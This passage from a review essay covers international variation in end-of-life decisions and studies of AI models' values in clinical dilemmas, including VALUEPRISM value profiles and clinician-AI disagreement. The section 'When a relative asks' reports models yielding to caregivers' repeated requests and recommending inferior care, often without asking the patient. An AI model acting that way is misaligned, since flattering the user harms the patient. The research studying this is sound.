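Doctors in the north limited treatment more often than doctors in the south, but the gap shrank from 22 percentage points to 8. The gap in how often they withdrew treatment barely changed, going from 18 points to 19. Doctors in the southern units came to accept limiting treatment, but they still mostly did it by not starting a treatment.

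Part of the overall rise comes from a change in which patients had limits on treatment. The share of these patients who left hospital alive rose from 5.5% in the earlier period to 20.4% in the later one, so doctors were apparently setting limits sooner or for people who were less ill. Among patients who died, the share with a limit still rose from 67% to 87%.

More seriously, the southern units may not have been typical. In the worldwide data from the same years, 22.5% of southern European patients died after a failed resuscitation, compared with 6% in the 12 southern units that took part twice. Units that volunteer for two studies of dying, 16 years apart, may be unusually interested in the subject. The convergence is real for these units, but most of southern Europe may have changed much less.

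### Law, money and beds

In *Derivation and performance of an end-of-life practice score*, Mentzelopoulos, Chen and colleagues (2022) tried to explain worldwide differences in end-of-life practice by how units and countries organise care for the dying. In countries with legislation on end-of-life care, 9.4% of the patients died after a failed resuscitation, compared with 21.6% elsewhere. A doctor who fears prosecution may keep resuscitating patients even when her own values favour letting them die.

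Their analysis of the 22 European units also links limits on treatment to palliative care consultations and, most strongly, to written protocols for relieving symptoms when treatment stops. The odds of a limit were about 15 times as high with such protocols, though the plausible range runs from 4 to 59, yet written guidelines on end-of-life decisions were associated with roughly half the odds. These associations are probably not both causal, especially as the units reported their practices years afterwards. Perhaps surprisingly, Catholic, Protestant and Jewish doctors were more likely to limit treatment than doctors with no religion, after adjustment for region and other factors.

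The score built from these practices improved predictions only slightly, and large differences between regions remained. Those differences could reflect values or anything else the researchers did not measure. Law also cannot be neatly separated from values. Israel, which Ethicus grouped with southern Europe, has a 2005 law that lets doctors withhold treatment from a dying patient but forbids them to switch off a ventilator in continuous use. Legislators made that distinction largely to respect Jewish religious law, so a researcher who adjusts for the law also removes some of the influence of values. At the same time, Israeli doctors have to obey the law even if they see no moral difference between the two acts.

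Doctors limit life support more often in richer countries. Lobo, De Simoni and colleagues (2017), in *Decision-Making on Withholding or Withdrawing Life Support in the ICU*, followed 9,524 patients admitted to 730 units in 84 countries over ten days in May 2012. They had expected more limits in poorer countries but found them for only 6% of patients there, compared with 14% in rich countries. Wozniak, Tabah and colleagues (2024), in *Variability in forgoing life-sustaining treatment practices in critically Ill patients*, examined 519 deaths among people who had caught bloodstream infections in hospital. The odds that doctors had decided to forgo treatment were about 1.8 times as high for each extra percentage point of national income spent on health. The severity of the patient's illness made no detectable difference. Wozniak and colleagues tested each factor separately, however, so other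 differences between countries could explain the link with health spending.

A shortage of intensive care beds can by itself make rates of treatment withdrawal differ between countries. Suppose two countries each have 100 gravely ill patients, and doctors in both think 40 of them are very unlikely to recover. In the first country, all 100 are admitted to intensive care, and doctors later withdraw treatment from those 40. The second has only 60 beds, so its doctors admit only the other 60. The records would show a withdrawal rate of 40% in the first country and zero in the second, even if the doctors' values were identical. When families run out of money and take a relative home, the records may also show no decision to stop treatment.

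### Hospitals in the same country

Lobo and colleagues found that decisions varied more between hospitals within a country than between countries. In a passage quoted in *To Withhold or Withdraw Life Support in the ICU*, they concluded that the culture of individual hospitals mattered as much as national culture.

Suppose three hospitals in one country limit treatment for 10%, 30% and 50% of their dying patients, and three in another country do so for 20%, 40% and 60%. The national averages, 30% and 40%, are clearly different. But in three of the nine possible pairings of hospitals across the two countries, the hospital from the country with the lower average has the higher rate. About 91% of the variance in hospital rates lies within the countries. Knowing which hospital a patient was in would therefore help predict her treatment much more than knowing only her country, which would be slightly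 better than guessing.

According to their records, American intensive care units also vary widely in their decisions about life-sustaining treatment. Doctors within a single unit differ too, and region and religion can hardly explain those differences, as Jensen points out in *Decisions to withhold or withdraw life-sustaining treatment*. Researchers who plan to compare AI models with communities in several countries will also face variation within each country, because a national average may describe few of the country's people.

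### Born at 22 weeks

A full pregnancy lasts about 40 weeks, and infants born at 22 to 24 weeks are among the most premature that intensive care can save. *Ethical and management dilemmas in the care of the newborn* (Voic, Caravia and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 papers on how doctors decide whether to treat these infants. It lists Britain among the countries that favour active treatment at 22 weeks, while France more often offers palliative care. British guidance permits treatment at 22 weeks after an assessment of the individual risks, but does not require it.

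Some of this could reflect how the two countries weigh survival against disability, since survivors at this age often have serious impairments. But survival rates also depend on policy. Suppose that in two countries, 30% of infants treated at 22 weeks survive. If one country treats 80 of every 100 infants born at that age and the other treats 10, 24 survive in the first and 3 in the second. Doctors who looked only at their own country's survival rate would find its policy sensible in both cases. The review cites survival rates at 22 weeks of 1% to 15%, and 40% in one small study. Differences in who received treatment probably account for some of that spread.

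Resources also matter. Romania sets its limit at 24 weeks, and its hospitals are short of equipment and trained staff. In a survey of 328 doctors from developing countries, 78% regarded infants born before 25 weeks as nonviable, which may be true where they work.

Countries also set an upper limit, beyond which doctors will generally treat the infant even if the parents object. Voic and colleagues put it at about 24 weeks in Canada and Australia, 26 in the Netherlands and 28 in China. Between the two limits, parents can choose, so this is one of the few areas of medicine where ordinary policy is close to the dissensus rule. How wide this range should be is itself a dispute about values, and parents and professionals tend to hold different views. In research that the review cites, a large majority of parents thought doctors should try to save every infant, whatever its weight or condition,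 but only 6% of health professionals agreed.

### Who should be told?

In the standard Western account of consent, the patient hears the diagnosis and then decides. *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy* (Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues, 1995) surveyed 800 people aged 65 or over in Los Angeles, 200 from each of four ethnic groups, on whether they agreed with this account.

| | Korean American | Mexican American | African American | European American |
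|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient should be told of a cancer that has spread | 47% | 65% | 88% | 87% |
| A patient should be told that an illness is terminal | 35% | 48% | 63% | 69% |
| The patient should decide about life support | 28% | 41% | 60% | 65% |

Korean and Mexican Americans tended to think the family should decide about life support. This is better evidence of differing values than most comparisons between countries, because everyone lived in one city under the same laws. The evidence isn't perfect, since the groups also differed in income and schooling.

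The survey is a poor guide to any one patient. A doctor who assumed that an elderly Korean American woman would not want to hear her diagnosis could easily be wrong, since nearly half of her group thought patients should be told. Attitudes also change. In 1961, about 90% of doctors surveyed at a Chicago hospital preferred not to tell patients that they had cancer. By 1979, 97% of doctors at another American hospital preferred to tell them. Better treatments and a new respect for autonomy probably contributed to that reversal.

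Before any results arrive, a doctor can ask the patient how much she wants to know and who she wants to make the decisions, rather than guess. If she says her son should handle everything, letting him do so follows the family's custom and respects her autonomy. The doctor's decision is harder if the son asks the doctor not to raise these questions with her at all.

### Fixing an answer by law

Some disagreements have to be settled by law. Surgeons cannot remove a heart for transplant until someone has established that the donor is dead, so the law has to define death. Most US states follow a model law from 1981, the Uniform Determination of Death Act. Under the act, people are dead if their circulation and breathing have irreversibly stopped, or if "all functions of the entire brain" have. But the standard tests do not check every function, and some patients who meet the criteria for brain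 death still have a working hypothalamus, which helps regulate hormones.

In 2021 the Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model state laws, appointed a committee to revise the Act. Its members disagreed about whether to change the definition to fit the tests, whether doctors need the family's consent to do the tests, and what to do about people who reject brain death. The commission paused the work in September 2023, so the 1981 wording remains the model.

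Under a 1991 New Jersey law, doctors may not declare a patient dead on brain criteria if they have reason to believe that this would violate the patient's religious beliefs. They must wait until the heart and breathing stop. In December 2013, doctors in California declared 13-year-old Jahi McMath brain-dead after complications from throat surgery. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where she was legally alive until her death in 2018. The exemption lets people with incompatible beliefs live under one statute, but it does not cover those who believe for secular reasons that a person with a beating heart is alive.

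Laws on assisted dying also combine a fixed rule with room for dissent. Oregon, whose law took effect in 1997, lets adults with six months or less to live obtain a lethal drug and take it themselves. Illinois adopted a similar law in December 2025. In the Netherlands a doctor may give the drug, and the patient need not be dying but must be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. In 2021 Canada dropped its requirement that death be reasonably foreseeable, but its parliament has repeatedly postponed extending the law to people whose only condition is a mental illness. In all these places, doctors who object may decline to take part.

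A country's laws are an unreliable guide to its people's values. In June 2024 about 55% of Slovenian voters supported assisted dying in a consultative referendum, and parliament passed a law allowing it in July 2025. That November about 53% voted to reject the law, which barred parliament from passing a similar one for a year. Support had fallen by only about eight percentage points among those who voted, and different people may have turned out, so most Slovenians may not have changed their minds.

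### What international statements agree on

Doctors from different countries can nevertheless agree on a good deal. In a worldwide survey, intensive care staff judged 81 draft definitions and statements about end-of-life care, which had been translated into six languages. After two rounds, 77 had met the threshold for agreement, which was acceptance by more than 80% of respondents. Fewer than half of the people invited replied, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject.

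Many of the recommendations in such statements are procedural. Mentzelopoulos and colleagues drew on them for several of the practices in their score, including regular family meetings and a daily discussion of whether treatment is still proportionate. A Greek and a Swedish doctor could both adopt these practices and still disagree about how small a chance of recovery justifies another week on a ventilator. Respondents' answers varied more by region when a statement concerned who has authority. For example, fewer doctors and nurses in eastern Europe and Asia accepted withdrawing treatment without the consent of the patient or a representative.

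Long, Brumback and colleagues found in *Agreement With Consensus Statements on End-of-Life Care* that the variation in responses came mainly from differences between individual clinicians. Reported agreement about a particular patient's care is harder to interpret. In *Consensus on treatment for residents in long-term care facilities*, which covered six European countries, care home staff reported that everyone involved had fully agreed on care in the last month of life for 83% of residents in Poland but 60% in Finland. Staff and families in Poland may have agreed more often, or those in Finland may have been more willing to say when they disagreed.

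The 80% rule can also hide a regional dispute. If 15% of respondents came from one region and all of them rejected a statement that everyone else accepted, the statement would still pass with 85% agreement.

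## Tests of the values AI models show in clinical dilemmas

Patients and doctors now ask AI language models clinical questions. Researchers can question a model more freely than they can question a doctor. They can give it the same case ten times, change one phrase, or tell it whose side to take.

### One boy, three letters

In 2024, Yu and colleagues told GPT-4 which side to take on whether a short 14-year-old boy should get growth hormone. They gave the model the same facts in three separate sessions. Asked to write as a paediatric endocrinologist seeking the insurer's approval, it urged treatment as soon as possible. Asked to reply as the insurer's representative, it refused approval. Asked to write as parents discouraging their son from treatment, it wrote a kind letter saying that true friends don't care how tall he is.

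The boy's bones look a year older than he is. This was presented in the doctor's letter as a sign that time was running out, and in the insurer's as a sign that he was growing as expected.

The letters are poor evidence of what GPT-4 would have recommended by default, because two of the three prompts specified the conclusion to argue for. Only the insurer's prompt left the answer open, and in response GPT-4 wrote a letter of refusal.

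*Systematic Characterization of the Effectiveness of Alignment in Large Language Models* (Kohane, 2024) compared three models' triage decisions with those of Kohane, who also co-wrote the growth hormone paper. He decided which patient in each of 200 invented pairs a doctor should see first, and the models then chose from the same pairs. Their agreement with him beyond chance was low, with a kappa of 0.17 for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.23 for Gemini Advanced. On the pairs marked as hard, no model scored above 0.11. Showing the models examples of his decisions did not reliably increase agreement. According to Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions — But For Whom?* (2025), the examples brought GPT-4's choices closer to his but moved Claude's further away.

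All these models are long out of date. Comparing them with one doctor is also a weak test, because low agreement with Kohane might only mean that Kohane is unusual among doctors.

### Fifty dilemmas

VALUEPRISM, a test by Chandak and colleagues, compares models with a panel of physicians. Each of its 50 cases has a short patient history and two medically reasonable recommendations. The history includes what the patient or family wants and why the decision can't wait. In one case, a baby born at 25 weeks has severe bleeding on both sides of her brain. Her parents want all life-sustaining treatment to continue, but several clinicians worry that the procedures are out of proportion. The respondent must either place a new line in a vein and keep her on the ventilator, or take her off it and keep her comfortable.

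GPT-5.2 drafted the cases from published ones. Physicians reviewed 110 drafts and rejected 60, often because the choice depended mainly on clinical evidence or because it was already clear who had the right to decide. They edited 24 of the 50 they kept, typically changing about two-fifths of the words. Because of this filtering, VALUEPRISM isolates values better than most vignette studies do, but not completely, since two doctors might still disagree about the baby's prognosis.

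The researchers scored each option on each of the four principles, giving it +1 if it promotes the principle, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. Respondents never see these scores. Each option must score lower than the other on at least one principle, so either choice involves a trade-off.

In one case, a doctor must decide whether to hold a patient in hospital involuntarily during a psychiatric emergency. The hold is coded as promoting beneficence and nonmaleficence and violating autonomy and justice. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that discharge is coded as promoting autonomy and justice and violating beneficence and nonmaleficence.

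| Principle | Hold | Discharge | Difference (Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | −1 | +1 | −2 |
| Beneficence | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Nonmaleficence | +1 | −1 | +2 |
| Justice | −1 | +1 | −2 |

A regression then looks for the four weights (w) that best predict a respondent's choices across all 50 cases. If p is the probability of choosing the first option,

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w_A Δ_A + w_B Δ_B + w_N Δ_N + w_J Δ_J

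For the psychiatric case, the right-hand side is 2 × (w_B + w_N − w_A − w_J). It equals zero for someone who weights all four principles equally, so that person would have a 50% chance of choosing the hold.

The last step turns the weights into shares that add up to 100%:

share of a principle = e^(w / 0.262) / (the sum of the same term for all four principles)

Chandak and colleagues chose 0.262 because it best recovered the known priorities of 500 simulated decision-makers. The four shares are the respondent's value profile.

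We can also use the published profiles to predict choices in this case. The pooled physicians' shares were 44% autonomy, 29% beneficence, 15% nonmaleficence and 13% justice, which implies a 46% chance of choosing the hold. GPT-5.2's shares were 6% autonomy, 68% beneficence, 12% nonmaleficence and 14% justice, which implies a 76% chance. These predictions depend on the assumed codes for discharge, and the profiles summarise behaviour over the whole test. In their actual answers to this case, both the physicians and the models were sharply divided.

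The shares make differences look larger than they are in practice. When one option promotes only autonomy and the other promotes only beneficence, the profiles imply that the physicians would choose autonomy 53% of the time and GPT-5.2 would choose it 35% of the time. That gap is substantial, but probably much smaller than a reader would expect from the shares alone, which are 44% and 6%.

### What the physicians and models chose

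Twenty-five US physicians, from residents to retired professors, answered all 50 cases. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.244, and in 24 cases no more than 70% of them chose the same option. The researchers built the cases to be divisive, so these figures don't measure how often doctors disagree in everyday practice. But they show that doctors who have the same facts and know the patient's wishes can still disagree substantially.

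In January 2026, Chandak and colleagues put each case to 12 models ten times. They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when all the answers match and 1 when they split evenly. For 11 of the 12 models the median was 0, so each gave the same answer every time in at least half the cases. The physicians' median was 0.855, equivalent to a split of 18 to 7. The models were about as consistent on cases that divided the physicians as on the others. The models also discussed principles on both sides before recommending one option, so a balanced explanation did not mean that the recommendation was likely to change if the case was put to the model again.

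This comparison is a little unfair to the models because it sets ten answers from one model against a single answer from each of 25 physicians. The model's answers are more like ten answers from one doctor. If one doctor's advice on an unchanged case varied from week to week, we would call the variation noise rather than pluralism.

The value profiles allow a fairer comparison, because each physician has one too.

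| | Autonomy | Beneficence | Nonmaleficence | Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians, pooled | 44% | 29% | 15% | 13% |
| Physician with the most weight on autonomy | 81% | 8% | 5% | 6% |
| Physician with the least | 17% | 55% | 13% | 16% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31% | 36% | 22% | 11% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 29% | 16% | 11% | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21% | 22% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 6% | 68% | 12% | 14% |

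Four models (GPT-5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro) gave autonomy only 6% to 13% of the weight and were further from the pooled profile than 95% of individual physicians. The other eight models fell within the physicians' range. Taking all four principles together, Chandak and colleagues found no significant difference between the models' variation and the physicians'.

All 12 models gave autonomy less weight than the pooled physicians did, and 17 of the 25 physicians gave it more weight than any model did. Individual physicians' profiles are rough estimates, since each rests on only 50 answers, but rounding or labelling is unlikely to explain such a one-sided pattern.

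This difference may not be a fault. The abstract of an earlier version, *What Does the AI Doctor Value?*, described some models as significantly underweighting patient autonomy. That wording implies that the physicians' weighting is right, but doctors are often wrong about what patients want. No patients took the test, so it can't show whether they would agree with the physicians or with GPT-5.2.

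### How firm are the profiles?

The codes are open to dispute. When eight physicians recoded the cases without seeing the original codes, any two of them agreed on a given code only 59% of the time, on average. They disagreed mostly about whether a principle was at stake, rather than which option it favoured. With the new codes, the top principle stayed the same for only six of the 12 models, and the full ranking for only two. The order of the models by distance from the physicians changed much less. A claim that a model is far from this panel is therefore safer than a claim that it puts beneficence first.

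Even the number of outliers depends on the statistical method. In an alternative analysis that pulled the physicians' profiles closer together, ten of the 12 models, rather than four, were more likely than not to fall outside the physicians' range. The panel was also a convenience sample of physicians, recruited mainly through academic medical centres, who each gave about an hour unpaid.

The profiles also go out of date quickly. In July 2026, Chandak and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model. Autonomy had risen from 6% to 12%, justice had fallen from 14% to 6%, and the majority answer had changed in six of the 50 cases. The new model fell just inside the physicians' range. Anyone who chose or rejected a model in January because of its profile would have needed to check again by the summer.

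Limiting answers to two fixed options makes them comparable, but it excludes much of what a good doctor would do, such as consulting a colleague, negotiating or delaying the decision. *The Missing Dimension in Clinical AI* (2026, led by Kohane and announced in the University of Minnesota's *What Values Are Embedded in Healthcare AI Tools?*) includes a dilemma that leaves room for a third answer. A young woman is in hospital with heart complications of anorexia. She refuses supplements and has not increased how much she eats in the past 24 hours, though her weight is stable. Should the team place a feeding tube against her will?

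Clinicians were split almost evenly, with 47% stressing her autonomy and 53% stressing the duty to prevent imminent harm. Fourteen language models also gave conflicting answers. Some recommended the tube, others accepting her refusal, and others watching and waiting. Some answers cited legal liability, which is not one of the four principles.

Clinicians might disagree about this case because they weigh autonomy and beneficence differently, but they might also disagree about how soon her heart could fail or whether her illness has impaired her ability to decide. The models could differ on the same points. A single case can't separate these explanations, but it does show that choosing a different model can change the advice.

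### A different set of cases, a different profile

The choice of cases can also change the result. In *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), including Chandak and Kohane, gave 11 models 208 two-option cases about rare diseases and coded the options on the same four principles. Every model favoured justice. When justice was on one side of a case, the models chose that side between 57% and 70% of the time. In VALUEPRISM, by contrast, GPT-5.2 put 14% of its weight on justice and Claude Opus 4.5 put 5%.

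The two studies used different model versions and measures, so their numbers aren't directly comparable. But the difference in their cases probably matters more. Rare-disease treatments can cost millions of dollars, and in many of the cases, a committee had to decide how to use scarce resources, a job that is largely about fairness.

Zhao and colleagues report that the models favoured equal distribution over need, but their coding makes this finding less clear. They defined equality by asking whether a very expensive therapy is justifiable when it uses a disproportionate share of a limited budget. A model that rejected a $2 million treatment could therefore be scored as favouring equality, even though "cost control" would describe the choice just as well.

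The models' choices also varied with who was deciding. Among the GPT models, the odds of choosing the autonomy option were 5.7 times as high when an individual made the decision as when a committee did, and 3.7 times as high when a medical team did. Zhao and colleagues call this an authority bias and worry that it will reinforce existing power. Some of the difference seems proper, since a patient's wishes should count for more when the decision is hers. The study also compared different cases instead of changing only the decision-maker in the same case, so the committee cases may have differed in other ways. No physicians answered these cases, so the study doesn't show whether doctors would have chosen differently.

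### One model, many patients

The variety across models does little to help a patient whose hospital or insurer has installed only one. Chandak and colleagues call this risk a "deployment monoculture", in which one highly consistent model becomes the default source of advice and its advice reflects the same priorities for everyone it serves.

Suppose 25 doctors split 18 to 7 on a case, as the panel typically did. A patient who consults two of them at random has a 42% chance of getting different answers. If she asks the same model twice, she will usually get the same answer and may take it for confirmation. Someone using a chatbot at home can try a different one, but a patient can't easily do that with software built into her hospital's records system.

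Relying on doctors doesn't guarantee a variety of views either, as the tonsillectomies in Morrisville showed. Where doctors do differ, a patient's treatment may depend on who is on duty, whereas a consistent model would at least treat similar patients the same way.

If all clinicians followed the same model, no colleague would see a case differently. Wilkinson and colleagues' dissensus rule depends on such disagreement, and so does a useful second opinion. Researchers would also lose comparisons like the one between high and low opioid prescribers. An update to the model could change the advice for every patient at once, even if neither the evidence nor what patients want had changed.

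All this assumes that the model applies its own weights. George would rather live with urinary symptoms than risk sexual dysfunction. If telling the model this is enough to change its advice, its default profile is less of a concern for him.

### Telling a model what the patient wants

In VALUEPRISM, Chandak and colleagues reversed value-laden phrases in the cases one at a time, for example so that a patient who had preferred one treatment now preferred the other. After these reversals, three models departed from their original majority answer in 23% of trials, compared with 3% when nothing had changed and under 9% when only the wording had. This early evidence supports the researchers' conclusion that the models responded more to substance than to wording. The recommendation stayed the same in about three-quarters of the trials with a reversal, but some of those answers may have been right,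 because the rest of the case could still support them.

In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested how patients' stated preferences affect the care that AI models recommend. The two patients came from American care records. One was having chemotherapy, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each patient either stated no preference or made one of 12 statements, such as that quality of life mattered more than length of life. Four models recommended care and rated how aggressive their recommendation was, from 1 to 5.

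| Model | Rating with no stated preference | Average change after a statement | Changes in the expected direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 points | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 points | 100% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 points | 75% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 points | 62.5% |

Every model acknowledged the patient's values every time, even when its rating barely changed. A doctor therefore can't rely on a line such as "taking your preferences into account" as evidence that the preferences affected the advice.

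Basu regards the changes as modest. They are between 13% and 27% of the largest change the scale allows. (The paper also gives a range of 3% to 7%, apparently because it divides by the length of the scale twice.) The right size is harder to judge, because a preference should change a recommendation if it moves the treatment threshold past the probability of disease, but otherwise may rightly change nothing. For example, someone with chest discomfort may need a prompt examination even if he strongly dislikes tests. The experiment can show that models differ, but it can't show which of them responded correctly without clinicians' judgements of how far each statement should have moved the advice.

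The study was also very small, with two patients and one answer per condition, and the models rated themselves. Basu tried six changes to the instructions given to GPT-5.2. The two most successful were making it score each option against the patient's values and making it state its own default leanings. These raised the share of changes in the expected direction from 50% to 62.5%, or from four to five of the eight statements scored.

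A hospital might instead write its own ethical policy into a model's standing instructions. In *MedConstBench*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this on ten open models that a hospital could run itself. They compared having no policy with three policies: the American Medical Association's principles, World Health Organization guidance on AI for health, and a short instruction to "first, do no harm". The other nine models graded each answer from 0 to 2 on how well it dealt with each of the four principles.

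On 400 clinical dilemmas, the WHO guidance produced the best overall score for eight of the ten models. For one small model, Llama-3-8B, it cut the score from 1.57 to 1.25 and made the answers worse on all four principles. The instruction to do no harm lowered the autonomy score for eight of the ten models. A policy that stresses one duty and omits the others may have this effect. A hospital would therefore need to test its policy on the model it uses.

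These grades measure something different from VALUEPRISM's weights. An answer can score well on all four principles at once. A model that discussed a patient's refusal at length and then advised overriding it might still score well on autonomy.

### When a relative asks

Pleasing the user is not always good for the patient, especially when they are different people. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 450 cases in which adult children asked about an elderly parent, parents asked about a child, or owners asked about an animal. In each case, clinical sources supported one course of action over another. The caregiver asked a neutral question in some conversations and wanted the inferior course in others. Another model played the caregiver for up to five exchanges.

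The models included recent ones such as GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. When asked neutrally, five of the six main models gave appropriate advice in at least 88% of their first replies. The researchers then measured how often a model that first gave appropriate advice later recommended inappropriate care. When a caregiver preferred the inferior course, that rate was 10 to 51 percentage points higher, depending on the model, than in neutral conversations of the same length.

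Most failures came after the first reply, so a test that stopped there would have missed them. Claude Sonnet 5 gave inappropriate advice in 7% of these cases at first, 42% after one follow-up and 70% by the fifth exchange. In one conversation, it offered an unnecessary acid-suppressing drug for a baby who was spitting up, even though it still raised clinical objections.

In 112 of the elder-care cases, Mishra and colleagues also compared the same request made by the patient and by the patient's adult child. Overall, the request had about the same effect whoever made it. A patient who asks for second-best care bears the consequences herself, but a son who asks for it may be saving himself trouble at his mother's expense. When the adult child asked, the models often went ahead without asking what the patient wanted.

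Some of these failures may be defensible. Of the caregiver styles tested, pleading practical difficulties raised the failure rate most. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate was 34% when the caregiver only stated a preference and 65% when the caregiver also stressed what was manageable. A doctor whose patient's daughter can't manage a demanding routine might reasonably settle for a simpler one that she will follow. The model that graded the answers was supposed to allow for the patient's circumstances, but the line between a sensible compromise and an inadequate substitute is partly a value judgement. Two medical trainees who reviewed 60 of the conversations also found more failures when the caregiver wanted the inferior course.

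Basu's results suggest that models are too rigid, while those of Mishra and colleagues suggest that they are too pliable. The studies used different models, but both results can be true. Basu's patients stated a general value once, whereas the caregivers in the Mishra study repeatedly asked for a particular treatment. Repeating a request does not make it a better guide to the patient's values.

### The Human Values Project

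None of these experiments compares models with the range of people who might use them. *The Human Values Project* (Kohane, 2025) proposed an international effort to do so. Its main component, the Clinical Decision Dynamics Study, would record what lay people and professionals decide in many clinical situations, and what they think they ought to decide. Harvard Magazine reported in 2025 that Kohane planned to test models in rural India and in Chinese and American cities, and to find out whether developers could adjust them to local values. When asked whether ethical codes would have to vary by ZIP code, Kohane replied that models can and should reflect such differences.

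The related studies that Kohane has since co-authored are much narrower in scope. VALUEPRISM's 25 physicians all practised in the United States and answered in English, and the rare-disease study compared models only with each other. Chandak and colleagues leave other languages and cultures to future work.

Recruiting respondents in more countries would not be enough to determine which values a local model should have. Hospitals within one country can differ from one another more than countries do, so the project would also have to decide how small a community can be and still get its own profile.

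## Studies of clinicians and AI systems that disagree

Doctors will sometimes think a model's advice is wrong, even if their hospital chose the model carefully. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) examine three rules that other writers have proposed for this situation: defer to the system, overrule it, or ask a second doctor.

### Defer, overrule or ask a colleague

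A doctor who disagrees with an AI system might defer to it because it may be more reliable than she is. Bjerring and Busch argue that a doctor who takes evidence seriously should adopt the verdict of a superior system, although they worry that this would undermine patient-centred medicine. Grote and Berens imagine a dermatologist and a program that classify a skin lesion differently, with about equal confidence. They think it would be reasonable to defer to the program, since it has probably learned from the opinions of several experts. Pozzi and colleagues reply that the doctor can see and talk to the patient, and that she will have to explain the decision afterwards.

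Laws and guidelines tend to favour overruling AI systems. The European Union's AI Act requires that people overseeing a high-risk system be able to disregard or reverse its output, and the World Health Organization wants clinicians to have the same power. Neither explains when a doctor should use that power. Overruling also has drawbacks. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes an endocrinologist who thinks a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. If she accepts the flag, the patient may have needless treatment. If she overrides it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, who may come to harm if the tool was right.

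Kempt and Nagel's "rule of disagreement" requires a second doctor's opinion whenever an AI system's diagnosis contradicts the first doctor's. They think a doctor and a program cannot give each other reasons or share responsibility, as two doctors can.

For a yes-or-no diagnosis, consulting a second doctor only when the first disagrees with the system has some mathematical appeal. Suppose the system and both doctors are each right 80% of the time, independently of one another. The first doctor and the system will both be right for 64% of patients and both wrong for 4%. The second doctor sees the other 32% and gets 80% of them right, so the overall accuracy is 64% + 25.6%, or about 90%. A majority vote of all three would be equally accurate, but the second doctor would have to see every patient.

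Nobody rechecks the 4% of patients for whom the doctor and the system agree on a wrong diagnosis, and there will be more of them if the system was trained on diagnoses by doctors who make the same mistakes. Pozzi and colleagues therefore object to assuming that agreement is harmless. A doctor may become more confident in a wrong diagnosis because the system gives the same one.

### A small clot in the lung

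Pozzi and colleagues test the three rules on an invented patient, a 75-year-old with sudden breathlessness, mild chest pain and a fast heartbeat. A scan shows a small clot in a minor artery of the lung. Anticoagulants, or blood thinners, would stop the clot from growing, but the patient has chronic kidney disease and has bled from the gut before. Clots this small may not need treatment, and guidelines leave the choice to the doctor.

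A hypothetical AI system that performs about as well as clinicians recommends a full dose of anticoagulants. The doctor would rather give nothing and monitor the patient closely, partly because the patient has had bad experiences with these drugs and worries about bleeding.

Some of this dispute is factual. The doctor and the system may differ on how likely the clot is to become dangerous, how much the drug would help and how likely it is to cause a bleed. Pozzi and colleagues suppose that the system compares the patient with others who are stable and otherwise healthy. Those patients are a poor match for someone with kidney disease and a history of bleeding, so the system may be underestimating the risk, an error that better data could correct.

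The rest of the dispute is about how bad a bleed is compared with a clot. Suppose that for every 100 patients like this one, a full dose prevents 4 dangerous clots and causes 3 serious bleeds.

| Plan | Clots prevented | Bleeds caused | Net benefit if a bleed is as bad as a clot | Net benefit if a bleed is twice as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dose | 4 | 3 | +1 | −2 |
| Monitoring | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

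With these figures, the system's plan is better under one weighting and the doctor's under the other. If the true number of bleeds were 5, monitoring would be better under both. With a more accurate system, we could find out whether the number is 3 or 5, but not whether a bleed is twice as bad as a clot. Agreeing to be careful would not settle which plan to choose because, as Pozzi and colleagues also point out, both plans are cautious, since one guards against a clot and the other against a bleed.

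They suggest that the doctor might reconsider and choose a short course of anticoagulants. This could be better than either original plan, but showing that would take evidence about the short course itself. If it prevented 3 clots and caused 1 bleed, it would score +2 on the first weighting and +1 on the second, the best score on both. If it prevented only 1 clot and caused 1 bleed, it would score 0 and −1, and nobody should prefer it.

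None of the three rules involves asking the patient. A doctor who defers to the system adopts the weighting built into it, one who overrules it uses their own, and one who seeks a second opinion brings in another doctor's. Pozzi and colleagues also object that a second opinion takes time, though this matters less for a stable patient whose doctor wants to wait anyway. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026) warns against making patients arbitrate between rival authorities they are not equipped to assess. As with conflicting second opinions, the warning applies to the facts, not to how much this patient would mind a bleed. In *Embracing Human-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi and Jongsma leave open whether doctors should tell patients about such disagreements. When the choice depends on the weighting, it is hard to see how the patient could decide without at least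 knowing that there are two reasonable plans.

Pozzi and colleagues conclude that no single protocol suits every disagreement. This gives a busy doctor little guidance, but their analysis suggests first finding out what information the system lacked, then correcting for it, and then checking whether the choice still depends on values.

### Wrong advice about diagnosis

Pozzi and colleagues' objection that claims about AI's accuracy are often inflated is getting weaker for diagnosis from written cases. In a 2025 randomised trial, *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians with conventional resources scored 75%. Those who saw an AI system's opinion before forming their own scored 85%, those who saw it afterwards scored 82%, and the system alone scored 87%. The order made no significant difference overall, but clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored about 9 points higher on the final diagnosis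 and next steps.

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, so the doctors who had the model would have done better to defer to it more.

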